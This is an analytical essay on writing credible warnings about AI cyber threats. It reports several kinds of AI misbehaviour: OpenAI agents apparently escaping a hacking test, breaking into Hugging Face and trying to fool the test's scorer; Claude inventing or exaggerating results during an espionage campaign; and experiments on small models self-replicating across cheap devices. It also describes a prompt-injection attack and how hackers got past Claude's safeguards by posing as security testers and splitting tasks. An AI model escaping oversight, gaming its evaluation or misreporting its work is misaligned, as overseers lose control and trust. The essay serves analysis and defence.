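Many people believe that stories of digital catastrophe make audiences give up. They often cite a 2016 study by Lawson and colleagues of reactions to *American Blackout*, a 2013 television drama about a cyberattack that cuts off electricity across the United States for ten days. In the drama, society collapses within days, the government can't cope, and even a family that has stockpiled food and weapons barely survives. Viewers are shown almost nothing useful they could do.

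Lawson and colleagues collected 16,501 tweets with the film's hashtag from the night of the broadcast and the following twelve hours. Two people read a random tenth of them and recorded whether each tweet mentioned the severity of the threat, the viewer's own risk, any response, or a fatalistic or avoidant reaction. About 16% of the sampled tweets were fatalistic or avoidant, and roughly 76% of those also expressed a sense of being at risk, compared with 29% of the others. Almost no tweets expressed confidence in being able to cope. The researchers concluded that extreme fear appeals without a clear remedy are counterproductive.

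The study doesn't establish this. It had no comparison group, so nobody knows what the same viewers would have written after a milder film or one with a remedy. The link between risk and fatalism is also partly built into the method, because someone who tweets that she wouldn't survive such a blackout is expressing both. She may be right about the blackout and still install her updates, but the researchers didn't measure what viewers did.

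The statistics are also unreliable, because the tests treated each tweet as an independent observation when about 70% of the tweets repeated other people's, sometimes with small changes. Even if the figures are right, only about a third of the tweets that expressed a sense of risk were fatalistic.

Later accounts have overstated what Lawson and colleagues found. In *Does Fear Work?*, Hochegger writes that many viewers of the film "seemed paralysed by fear" and showed less motivation to protect themselves. Lawson and colleagues had called their analysis preliminary, and they did not measure motivation before or after the film.

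An experiment on identity theft tests the idea more directly. Stern, Craig and Kumar (2022), in *Scary Stories*, varied both the level of threat and the effectiveness of the remedy. The more threatening message increased people's intention to act. People felt less hopeless when the remedy seemed more effective. So a remedy probably does protect against hopelessness, as Witte's model predicts, but the greater threat didn't make people give up. (Whether doom stories that fail to come true weaken later warnings is a different question.)

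### The missing specialists

None of this research was designed for the people who would receive a warning about an AI agent. The security meta-analyses cover computer users at home or at work. In *Scoping the ethical principles of cybersecurity fear appeals*, Dupuis and Renaud (2020) asked 11 security chiefs about sending fear appeals to others, and got the recipients' point of view from members of an online crowdsourcing platform.

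Recent work has the same gap. *Examining University Students' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) Verification Intention* (2026) applies protection motivation theory to AI, but it studies students and measures what they intend to do. *Actionable Cybersecurity Notifications for Smart Homes* (2025) tests the length and complexity of messages for people with connected devices at home. Morrow (2025), in *Overcoming resistance to cybersecurity awareness training*, compares stories, humour and fear as ways to make security training more persuasive.

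When people reading a security message are busy, their intentions are a poor guide to what they do. *A Systematic Review of Security Communication Strategies* (2025) cites a phishing experiment in which how severe people thought the consequences would be didn't predict what they did. Haag and colleagues mention another experiment in which 1,402 of 1,800 students ignored a message about an invented threat and didn't install the recommended program. The researchers didn't find out why, and some students may have recognised that the threat wasn't real.

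Specialists probably differ from students in several relevant ways. They can judge for themselves whether a remedy works, so an exaggerated promise could make them trust the sender less. They usually have the skill to carry it out but may lack the authority, and assuring them that the step is easy doesn't solve that. Some have also put months of work into the system that the warning is about. In an experiment that Haag and colleagues cite, women who drank coffee were less convinced than other women by a message linking coffee to a disease. A team that has just launched an AI agent may be similarly hard to persuade that the agent is dangerous.

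### Is it right to frighten people?

Dupuis and Renaud examine the ethics of frightening messages from three positions. On a Kantian view, people are entitled to make their own decisions, and manipulating them is wrong even for a good cause such as a safer network. A utilitarian asks whether the benefits for everybody outweigh the anxiety the messages cause. Someone applying a theory of justice asks whether the people affected would accept the treatment as fair, and is especially concerned about groups that are already vulnerable or that the message might stigmatise.

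The Kantian objection is strongest against messages that use fear to stop people from thinking. It is much weaker against an accurate account of a danger, because an administrator can't decide freely about a risk she doesn't know about. Some readers will find an accurate account frightening, but omitting the danger to spare them would also deny them a choice.

Utilitarians have to judge frightening messages by their effects, and the evidence gives little support for extreme fear. If a terrifying message works no better than a worrying one, the extra distress has no benefit to justify it. Frightening people is even harder to justify when they can't act on the warning. If only the administrator controls an AI assistant's settings, a company that frightens three hundred employees about it causes anxiety with almost no benefit.

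Wall and Buche also raise a political objection. They argue that security managers often treat employees as threats to control, and that a frightening message can stop people from discussing whether the rules are sensible. If a company warns its staff that anyone who pastes files into an unapproved chatbot could ruin the business, employees may hesitate to mention that the approved assistant is too slow to use, which the security team needs to know. Explaining the reasons for the warning and inviting replies would reduce this problem with little extra effort.

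### Rewriting a warning about prompt injection

Suppose the supplier of the administrator's assistant has drafted this warning:

> Prompt injection is a severe and growing threat to AI assistants. A successful attack could be catastrophic for your organisation. Please remain vigilant and take appropriate security measures.

It is all threat, and the administrator couldn't tell from it what to do on Monday morning. A better version might read:

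> Your assistant reads email from outside the company and can search your shared drive. A stranger can hide instructions in an email, and the assistant may follow them and send out files it finds, including payroll records and saved passwords. Please remove the payroll and password folders from the assistant's search, under Settings, Data sources. The assistant then can't open or leak the files in those folders, but it could still leak other files and the emails themselves. Staff can still open both folders. If you don't control this setting, please forward this message to the person who does.

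The product and its menu are invented, and nobody has tested either message. The main changes have some support from research, mostly with other audiences:

| Change | Finding behind it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the attack and the files at risk | Schuetz and colleagues: concrete messages increased fear and compliance | Participants were computer users |
| State that this reader is exposed | Tannenbaum and colleagues: severity together with personal risk had a clearer effect on behaviour than severity alone | The comparison is between different studies |
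| Explain why the step works | Bigsby and Albarracín: effect of 0.35 with such information, 0.18 without | Mostly health messages |
| Ask for one change instead of vigilance | Tannenbaum and colleagues: 0.43 for one-time actions, 0.21 for repeated ones | One-time actions may differ in other ways |
| Point out that staff keep their access | Lowry and colleagues: the rewards of ignoring advice work against protection | Doesn't show that this sentence would help |
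| Drop "catastrophic" | Tannenbaum and colleagues: no clear gain from high over moderate fear | Only 21 samples |

The sentence about what the assistant could still leak is included because it's true and a specialist would notice its absence. It may not make the message much less persuasive. In Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, messages that cast doubt on the remedy did no worse than messages that didn't discuss whether the remedy worked, though only 17 comparisons included such doubts.

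The meta-analyses don't clearly support including the menu path, because instructions count as information about the reader's ability, and such information made no measurable difference. But the administrator still needs to know where the setting is. The request to forward the message is included because practitioners often assume that a threat is someone else's job.

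## What makes a written warning credible to security specialists?

Security specialists are more willing to believe a warning when it explains how the danger would arise. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI agents might soon be able to take over the internet. Several well-known specialists dismissed the forecast, partly because he hadn't explained how this could happen. A month later, Anthropic published experiments that partly explained how a smaller danger could arise. Specialists received this claim better, but the most prominent critic wasn't persuaded.

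The rewritten prompt-injection warning described an attack that researchers had already carried out, so the administrator could test her own assistant. She can't test a forecast that way, and has to judge the reasoning and the person who made it. The evidence on how specialists judge forecasts is mainly remarks by about twenty people whom journalists chose to quote. It shows what they objected to, but not how common those objections are.

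### The Hugging Face incident

Amodei based the argument on an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into the platform's systems. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills before release. Sabin reports that it had turned off their safety classifiers, the filters that normally block harmful use. According to Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?*, around 1,200 agents began communicating on a message board, and 700 of them coordinated an attack. Their main aim was apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

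Amodei acknowledged that the attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but argued that a more capable swarm, equally prone to attack targets nobody had given it, could have caused a catastrophe. He also pointed out that other companies, including his own, had had similar but less severe incidents. Anthropic's Claude had breached three organisations' systems during security tests.

The incident is good evidence that a large group of agents can break out of a test, work together and attack a company nobody asked them to attack. It is weaker evidence about agents in ordinary use, because these agents were taking a hacking test with their filters off. It doesn't show that agents could seize much of the internet and hold it while people tried to remove them.

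### The forecast and its critics

Amodei published his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes the forecast in full. He worried that 6 to 12 months later, between March and September 2027, a swarm of this kind "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" through a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked devices under an attacker's control. He also worried that the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

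If nothing has happened by then, Amodei won't necessarily have been wrong, because he wrote about what a swarm could be capable of. He could fairly reply that the capability existed and nobody lost control of it. He also didn't define "taking over". Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that the more useful question was what the phrase meant operationally. A botnet that controlled 1% of the world's connected devices would be enormous but would leave the rest under their owners' control.

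Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said Amodei's claim about AI agents and a botnet was "not a credible warning". *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports his objection that Amodei hadn't explained how the agents would break in, how the botnet would survive or how it would evade law enforcement. Greg Notch, of the security company Expel, called the idea "far-fetched" and told Sabin that anyone can invent science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how the concept would become reality.

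Other specialists had practical reasons to think a takeover impossible or very unlikely. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, saw "zero chance" that Anthropic's most capable models could copy themselves out and run elsewhere, because those models need machines that are "functionally supercomputers". Johnson contrasts this with a claim by Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, that humans couldn't unplug a deployed model because it would copy itself to thousands of computers. Tait's is a strong objection to the idea that the largest models could escape. But a swarm could attack other systems from the computers it already runs on, and smaller models need much less hardware.

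Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed out that an ordinary botnet costs its owner little to run, whereas an AI swarm also needs a model and the computing power to run it. If attackers use a commercial model, its provider can notice and cut them off, and if they use an openly available one, they have to pay for the computing. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". These constraints would be much weaker if the agents could run on the hijacked devices themselves.

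Vishal Misra of Columbia University questioned the scale of the threat. He told CBS News for *Could AI really take over the internet?* that the internet's diversity is a defence, because there is no central switch or single operating system to compromise.

Some of the irritation may have come from years of sales talk. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), MalwareTech, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, complains about security companies that say only AI can stop attacks at "machine speed". He points out that worms spread by themselves long before language models existed, and that the defences that stop them don't require AI. He was criticising vendors, not Amodei, but specialists who shared his annoyance were unlikely to welcome another dramatic claim from a company that sells AI.

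### Most supporters defended a smaller claim

Most of the specialists who took the danger seriously described harm well short of a total takeover. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage by compromising a few widely used software providers. Jack Nelson, the security chief at Ivanti, said thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions could cause meaningful disruption. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, worried about an industrial disaster and told CBS News that "it doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster". Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, went further, saying AI could in principle take over the internet.

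Some of the sceptics also thought the recent attacks were serious. One of them, Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who leads threat intelligence at SentinelOne, complained that people were using cybersecurity as an excuse for "AI doomer arguments". Much of the disagreement was therefore about the phrase "entire internet". Amodei would probably have met less resistance if he had warned of a botnet of several million devices, though he might also have received less attention.

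Anthropic's chief executive wrote his essay mainly for AI companies and governments, not security specialists. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* explains that he wanted companies to let in independent evaluators and agree on common standards, and governments to coordinate the pace of development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to let in evaluators too, so the essay had some success with its intended readers. But Altman's support for the remedy adds little evidence for the botnet forecast, and the forecast included no action for administrators to take.

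### Small models and cheap TV boxes

On 12 October, Anthropic researchers published a more detailed account of a narrower danger. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined whether small AI models, defined as those with up to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), could spread across cheap internet-connected devices.

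They tested parts of the process separately. The table draws on their post and on Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*.

| Question | Result | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Can cheap devices run a model? | Fifteen TV boxes costing about $55 each ran one together, at well under a word per second | Whether hijacked boxes in different homes could do so reliably |
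| Can a small model get itself running on unfamiliar hardware? | A model with 9 billion parameters succeeded on eight of nine types | Whether it could do so on devices it had broken into |
| Can a model copy itself from device to device? | GLM-5.2, a more capable model, reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials | Whether a small model could, and whether either could get past real defences |
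| Could the copies keep spreading while defenders fought back? | Not tested | How fast they would spread and how long they would last |

Small models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them, and none completed the whole process reliably. Readers of the news coverage could easily miss this. Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026) describes what the small models could do, then says "the models" replicated across a test network, without mentioning that it was a more capable model that did this.

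The researchers also made the break-in easy by leaving the simulated devices without passwords. Even under those conditions, four successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 28% to 99%. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that the experiments did not show a model spreading through commercial data centres.

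Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small replicators "may be possible soon after". They expect such a worm to spread slowly, with infections doubling over days. If infections doubled every three days, a worm that began on one device would take about nine weeks to reach two million, roughly the size of Kimwolf, a botnet made up mostly of TV boxes. That calculation leaves out failed infections, devices that owners clean up and the limited supply of vulnerable devices. Defenders might therefore have weeks to respond if somebody noticed the worm early.

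### Who was persuaded?

The experiments weakened Lee's objection, because hijacked devices could supply some of the computing power. They also partly answered Martin's question about survival, since a model spread over many devices could not be shut off from one central place. Tait's objection still stands because it was about the most capable models.

But these answers were partial and concerned a smaller threat. Amodei had written about a swarm more capable than OpenAI's, while Zhou and Freeman studied weak models that might spread slowly through badly protected devices. Zhou and Freeman's results are a good reason to take such a slow worm more seriously, but only a slight reason to expect a takeover of the entire internet.

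Martin wasn't persuaded by the experiments. He told Global News that running a small model on cheap TVs "does not a security crisis make", and described the post as an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration". In September he had said there was no mechanism, but in October he thought the results were too modest to justify the alarm. The second disagreement is easier to settle, because further tests could show whether small models can get into protected devices. Neither Global News nor Engadget quoted Tait or Lee in October, so it's unclear whether the experiments changed their minds.

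Specialists who hadn't appeared in the September coverage were more receptive. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech has studied worms since the early 2000s and co-wrote a study of Mirai, a botnet of cameras and routers that knocked Amazon, Twitter and other sites offline for many users in 2016. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, he says he expects self-replicating models to appear, but he calls the break-in used in the test trivial and the term "self-replicating" somewhat misleading. He thinks AI will mainly change who does the work of building botnets, and that the main defences will still be patches, isolation and good passwords. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, would have predicted serious worry from about summer 2027, slightly later than Anthropic.

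Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Global News that the post made more sense as a hypothetical than as a prediction. She said the likelihood was unknown, but neither zero nor a certainty.

Engadget also asked whether the research was marketing, because Anthropic filed to go public soon afterwards. Canal thought it more likely that AI companies feared one another's recklessness. Outsiders can't settle that question, and a company with a motive to exaggerate may still be right, so it is more useful for them to examine the evidence. The October post described a particular experiment that Bailey could criticise, whereas critics of the September forecast could mostly just point out what was missing.

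### A hundred signatures

On 27 August, two weeks before Amodei's essay, more than 100 signatories, including the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published an open letter about AI and cyberattacks. They wrote that there was a "limited window" to strengthen defences, CBS News reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*.

The letter's central claim was much easier to accept than Amodei's, because criminals were already using AI and few specialists would argue against better defences. But the letter doesn't say when its "limited window" closes, so nobody could ever show that this claim was wrong. The number of signatures also adds less than it seems to, because a hundred people who sign a text that a few of them drafted haven't made a hundred separate assessments. Some of the companies that signed sell both the AI and the protection against it. Still,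 their signatures show that the people who build the technology were willing to be associated with the concern.

### What does "unlikely" mean?

British government analysts use a fixed scale for probability words, called the probability yardstick. The National Cyber Security Centre used it in its 2025 assessment of how AI would affect cyber threats up to 2027.

| Words | Approximate probability |
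|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

The gaps between the scale's ranges are deliberate, because analysts usually can't tell 36% from 38%. Without the scale, many readers would take "unlikely" to mean well below 25%. Amodei's "could" is compatible with any probability above zero.

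The centre judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of hacking operations more effective and efficient, and that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. The first judgement was fairly safe, because even a tiny improvement would make it true. The second was bolder, but whether it holds depends on what counts as "advanced". No human directed the OpenAI agents to attack Hugging Face, so some readers could argue that such an attack has already happened, while others could reply that the assessment was about attackers' operations and not a test that went wrong. A probability scale doesn't help much if readers can't agree on what would count as the event.

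Britain's AI Security Institute was more precise about what its tests could show. In RepliBench, a set of tests published in 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues divided self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, copying a model's files out of its maker's systems, setting up copies on other computers, and keeping those copies there. They found that leading models did not yet pose a credible threat but were improving rapidly. The institute added that a model that succeeded on every part still might not be able to replicate itself from start to finish.

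That reassurance soon became outdated. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an expert says that Anthropic's leading models went from 6% to 81% end-to-end success within 12 months on another replication test. An assessment of AI abilities therefore needs to include the date it was made, and probably a date after which readers should no longer rely on it.

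### Lawson's four tactics

Sean Lawson, who led the study of tweets about the blackout film, listed four rhetorical tactics in an October 2026 case study: conflation, strategic ambiguity, appropriation and determinism. In the ordinary sense of the words, conflation is treating different dangers as one, and strategic ambiguity is keeping a claim too vague to refute. Appropriation is borrowing someone else's incident, vocabulary or authority, and determinism is presenting an outcome as inevitable.

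Three of the labels fit the September forecast to some degree. Amodei moved from an attack on one company to control of the whole internet, which looks like conflation. He also left "taking over" undefined. Guerrero-Saade's complaint that cybersecurity was being used as an excuse is close to a charge of appropriation. The determinism label fits poorly, because Amodei wrote "could" and proposed a way to reduce the danger.

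Sound warnings can also fit the labels meant for unsound ones. After EchoLeak, the email attack on Copilot, Adir Gruss argued from that single case that AI agents in general shared the weakness because of how they work. A strict reader could accuse him of conflation, appropriation and determinism, yet the later attack on ChatGPT supported his claim. A researcher who has good reason to withhold details until a flaw is fixed will also sound vague.

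A bad warning can also avoid all four tactics. For example, someone could make up a probability and announce a 60% chance that a named worm will infect 50,000 routers by June.

So the list is a poor test of whether a warning is true, but it suggests useful questions. A reader who suspects conflation can ask which danger the author means. For ambiguity, the reader can ask what would count as the event; for appropriation, whether the borrowed incident supports the conclusion; and for determinism, what could prevent the event.

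### What a checkable warning states

The objections to Amodei's forecast suggest six things a warning should state. Martin wanted the mechanism. Tait's and Lee's objections were about the conditions, such as the hardware a model needs. Ji pointed out that nobody knew the probability. Readers also need a date that makes the claim falsifiable, early signs to look for before then, and an action they can take.

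| Element | September forecast | October post |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | A swarm creates a botnet, with no steps given | Small models copy themselves across poorly protected devices |
| Conditions | More capable agents with similar misalignment | Small models keep improving at their historical rate |
| Probability | "Could" | "May" |
| Date | March to September 2027 | Ability by the end of 2026, replicators possible "soon after" |
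| Early signs | None | Very large downloads to newly infected devices and unusual traffic between machines |
| Action | AI companies and governments slow development | Internet providers restrict infected customers, and regulators ban easily guessed passwords |

The two early signs come from TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*. An analyst can look for both in network records, which makes the October post far more useful to a practitioner than the September forecast. Neither text gives a probability for its main claim.

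A version with all six elements might read like this, with invented numbers:

> We estimate a 20% chance that, by 12 September 2027, a worm that runs a language model on hijacked devices will infect at least 100,000 devices without a person directing its spread. We will count the forecast as correct if two independent security companies confirm such an outbreak. Our estimate assumes that small models keep improving and that most cheap devices stay as badly protected as they are now. An early sign would be TV boxes or cameras downloading files of several gigabytes for no clear reason. We recommend that people who manage such devices change the default passwords and put the devices on a separate network.

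This warning claims less than a takeover of the entire internet, but Martin could dispute its mechanism and Lee could dispute the 20% figure. An administrator who believed neither side could still change the passwords.

### Scoring a probability

If a warning gives a probability for a clearly defined event, anyone can score it afterwards. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

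| Stated probability | Score if it doesn't happen | Score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 |

Forecasters do best on average under this rule by stating what they believe. Suppose the true chance is 20%. A forecaster who exaggerates and says 70% should expect a score of 0.2 × 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.49 = 0.41, where lower is better. One who says 20% should expect 0.16. One who dismisses the danger and says 0% should expect 0.20, because the event will happen one time in five and the score will then be 1.

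Readers need a series of forecasts from the same person or organisation to judge whether the probabilities are reliable, because a single result tells them little. If a predicted worm doesn't appear by September 2027, a forecaster who said 20% will look better than one who said 70%, even though 70% might have been the right probability.

Warnings are also hard to score because people may act on them. If internet providers had isolated infected devices in response to the warning and stopped the worm, the forecaster would have received a worse score because the warning worked. One remedy is to give two probabilities, perhaps 20% if nothing changes and 5% if providers act, and score only the one whose condition came true.

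A low probability can still be a serious warning, though people who warn about disasters may avoid giving one because it sounds like reassurance. A 5% chance of $200 billion in damage is an expected loss of $10 billion, which would justify a lot of spending on prevention. If the disaster doesn't happen, as is likely, a forecaster who said 5% gets an excellent Brier score of 0.0025, where 0 is perfect.

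Amodei's forecast can't be scored because it has no probability and no agreed event. Zhou and Freeman's year-end projection also lacks a probability, but it is easier to check. In January 2027, Anthropic could run the best small model through the same test five times and see whether it reaches all eight devices as often as GLM-5.2 did.

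## What must a threat report contain to be believed and used?

Defenders can use a threat report that contains traces to search for, techniques specific enough to detect, and a description of the victims. They have good reason to believe it if someone other than the author can check the evidence. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign run largely by its model Claude. The report contained little that outsiders could search for or check, and many specialists dismissed it. Anthropic and other companies have since published more detailed reports, but apparently no victim or government has publicly confirmed the 2025 campaign.

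### Putting a report to work

Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (31 July 2026) is a good example of a conventional report. It describes hackers who tampered with guest Wi-Fi at hotels and similar venues and sent users to fake Microsoft sign-in pages or fake updates that contained malware.

When the administrator reads the report, she first has to decide whether her company is a likely target. Microsoft attributes the campaign to part of Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group mainly spies on governments, diplomats, non-governmental organisations and IT providers. She can probably deal with the report later if her company makes furniture, but not if it supplies software to ministries and its staff travel a lot.

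Next she searches her logs. Microsoft lists 12 indicators and the date it first saw each one. The earliest is 27 February, so logs that go back only to May can't rule out earlier contact. A match would show her which laptop to examine. Finding no match is weaker evidence, because the attackers may have used other addresses, and an employee's own phone leaves nothing in the company's logs.

She can also write detection rules from the techniques. A laptop automatically tests its connection when it joins a Wi-Fi network with a sign-in page. Microsoft supplies a ready-made search for programs and compressed files that appear on the laptop within two minutes of that test. Microsoft warns that some matches will be harmless, but the search still works after the attackers rebuild their malware.

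Even if she finds nothing, she can block one of the attackers' methods, device code phishing. The attacker starts signing in to a Microsoft account, gets a code, and persuades the victim to enter it on Microsoft's real website, which signs the attacker in as the victim. Microsoft recommends blocking device code sign-in wherever possible.

She would take most of these steps whoever the attackers were. Attribution mainly helps her judge whether they would want anything from her company or come back. A confidence level shows how good the analysts think their evidence is, but she needs their reasons to form her own opinion. Microsoft gives some, such as similar phishing methods and victims in earlier operations.

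| Part of a report | Use to a defender | Microsoft, July 2026 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | Judging whether she is a likely target | Users of hotel and other guest Wi-Fi | About 30 unnamed organisations in four sectors |
| Indicators | Searching her logs | Four domains, six network addresses and two file hashes | None |
| Techniques | Writing detection rules | Specific files, settings and searches | Six phases, with tools described only by type |
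| Attribution | Anticipating the attackers' aims | Russian intelligence, with reasons | Chinese state, without reasons |
| Limits | Knowing what remains uncertain | First break-in still under investigation | Claude invented some results |
| Outside evidence | Checking the author's word | Another company, ReliaQuest, had described part of the campaign | None |
| Advice | Reducing her exposure | Detailed settings | Mostly to try AI for defence |

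### The campaign that Anthropic described

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic says it detected in mid-September. A group that the company named GTG-1002 attacked roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. The hackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to ordinary security-testing programs such as network scanners and password crackers. To get past Claude's safeguards, they claimed to be testing defences for a legitimate security firm and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless one at a time.

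A person chose each target. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for a flaw and wrote code to exploit it, and a person approved the break-in. Once inside, Claude collected passwords and worked out what each one opened, and a person authorised their use to go deeper into the network. Claude searched the databases and sorted the contents by their value to a spy, and a person made the final decision about what to steal. In the blog post accompanying the report, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign.

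Anthropic also admitted that Claude frequently exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. The hackers had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The company acknowledged that it could see only how the hackers used Claude, not what they did with other models.

### 80 to 90% of what?

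Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude did 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work. The company says it inferred this from the pace and pattern of the activity, but doesn't say what it counted.

Anthropic puts human effort at 10% to 20%, but this doesn't seem to be a share of time. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the person spent two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a database, and the person spent five to 20 minutes. If the shorter runs also took less of the person's time, people accounted for only 3% to 5% of the total time.

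The figure probably also leaves out the biggest human contribution. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people built the framework, the software that passed tasks to Claude and tracked the results, and that this was the hardest part. He estimated that a campaign like this would have taken a team of about ten without AI. That estimate is rough too, but it gives defenders a better idea of how many more attacks the same hackers could attempt.

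The speed of the requests is good evidence of automation, since nobody can type several requests a second. But a simple script could send requests just as fast, so the speed doesn't show how much Claude decided for itself.

Anthropic's blog post first gave that speed as thousands of requests per second. A day later Anthropic corrected it to thousands of requests, often multiple per second, which is hundreds of times slower. In the meantime, Mike Bell, founder of the security company Suzu Labs, had used the wrong figure in SC Media's *Anthropic’s AI disclosure* to ask how the hackers had paid for it all.

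### What the critics said

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that Anthropic's report had no indicators of compromise and described off-the-shelf techniques that existing tools already detect. He thought its operational impact should likely be zero, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). The technology site The Stack quotes a hacking specialist known as djnn, who asked which tools the attackers had used, what they had stolen and how a security team could recognise an AI agent in its network. A month before Anthropic's report, the security company Volexity had published one on a suspected Chinese group that used language models, and included both indicators and techniques.

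The criticism about missing indicators is fair. Beaumont's point about known techniques is weaker, because Anthropic itself had said that the hackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. It claimed that the way Claude combined them was new. If Anthropic is right about the handful of successful intrusions, then in those cases existing detection tools failed to stop the hackers, or nobody acted on the alerts in time.

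heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that the attackers could get AI models to do what nobody else could. His doubt was reasonable in November 2025, but by July 2026 a language model had carried out most of the JadePuffer ransomware attack, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face without being told to. These cases make Anthropic's account more plausible, though they don't confirm it.

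Other critics suspected a commercial motive. Daniel Card, a security researcher, called the announcement a marketing stunt. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta also had a stake in the argument, since it had released openly available models. Anthropic did benefit from some of what it wrote, since it sells the kind of AI it advised security teams to try. But a pure advertisement would probably have left out that Anthropic's model invented results and that hackers had fooled its safeguards.

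Specialists also questioned the link to China. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it would have made more sense for a Chinese state group to build its own system than to use an American one whose maker could catch it. She thought the hackers might have wanted to be seen. China's Foreign Ministry said that China doesn't support hacking, according to a *New York Times* report repeated in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

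Anthropic declared "high confidence" in the attribution without explaining why. Klein later gave some reasons to CyberScoop. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. The office hours are weak evidence, because a private contractor could keep them and a careful impostor could fake them. The overlap with earlier hackers could be strong evidence, but outsiders can't assess it without the details. Klein said there was more he couldn't share.

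### What an AI company can and can't see

The research company Forrester defended the disclosure in *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act*, arguing that only AI vendors can see enough of how attackers use their models. Anthropic could read in its own records which instructions a person gave to the model and which steps the model chose. An ordinary security company finds malware and network traffic on its customers' machines. Those traces may show that somebody broke in very quickly, but they seldom show the person's instructions or the model's choices.

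Anthropic couldn't look inside the victims' networks. It learned about break-ins largely from what passed through Claude, and Claude sometimes produced false reports of success. Anthropic says it "validated" a handful of intrusions but doesn't say how. Confirmation from a victim would therefore be especially valuable.

The limited view doesn't explain why the report had no indicators. Claude had written attack code and controlled tools on remote machines, so Anthropic probably had code samples and network addresses. Klein confirmed that the company had indicators and said it had shared them with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but didn't want to make them public.

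There are good reasons to share such details privately. An attack written for one organisation's systems may reveal which organisation it was, and the hackers could learn from a published list what investigators know. But the administrator isn't in those private circles, so she can only hope that Anthropic, which says it notified affected organisations as appropriate, would have written to her if her company had been among the 30.

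Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures. She also wanted to know how often people had stepped in. Anthropic could have released much of this without identifying a victim.

### Has anybody confirmed it?

The day after the report came out, Bell listed the evidence that would make it more convincing: indicators that independent researchers could analyse, victim statements, government confirmation, outside validation of the attack pattern, and more about how Anthropic detected the campaign. Most of this still seems to be missing from the public record.

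Anthropic has since added some technical detail. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) reported in June that the hackers had run Claude Code on Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security-testing tools. They counted 30 techniques from ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the non-profit MITRE. Forrester had wanted such a mapping from the start. But Guru and colleagues point out that dozens of less dangerous attackers used about as many techniques. They also note that ATT&CK has no category for a model that links the steps together by itself, so even a complete mapping would have left out the part that Anthropic considered new.

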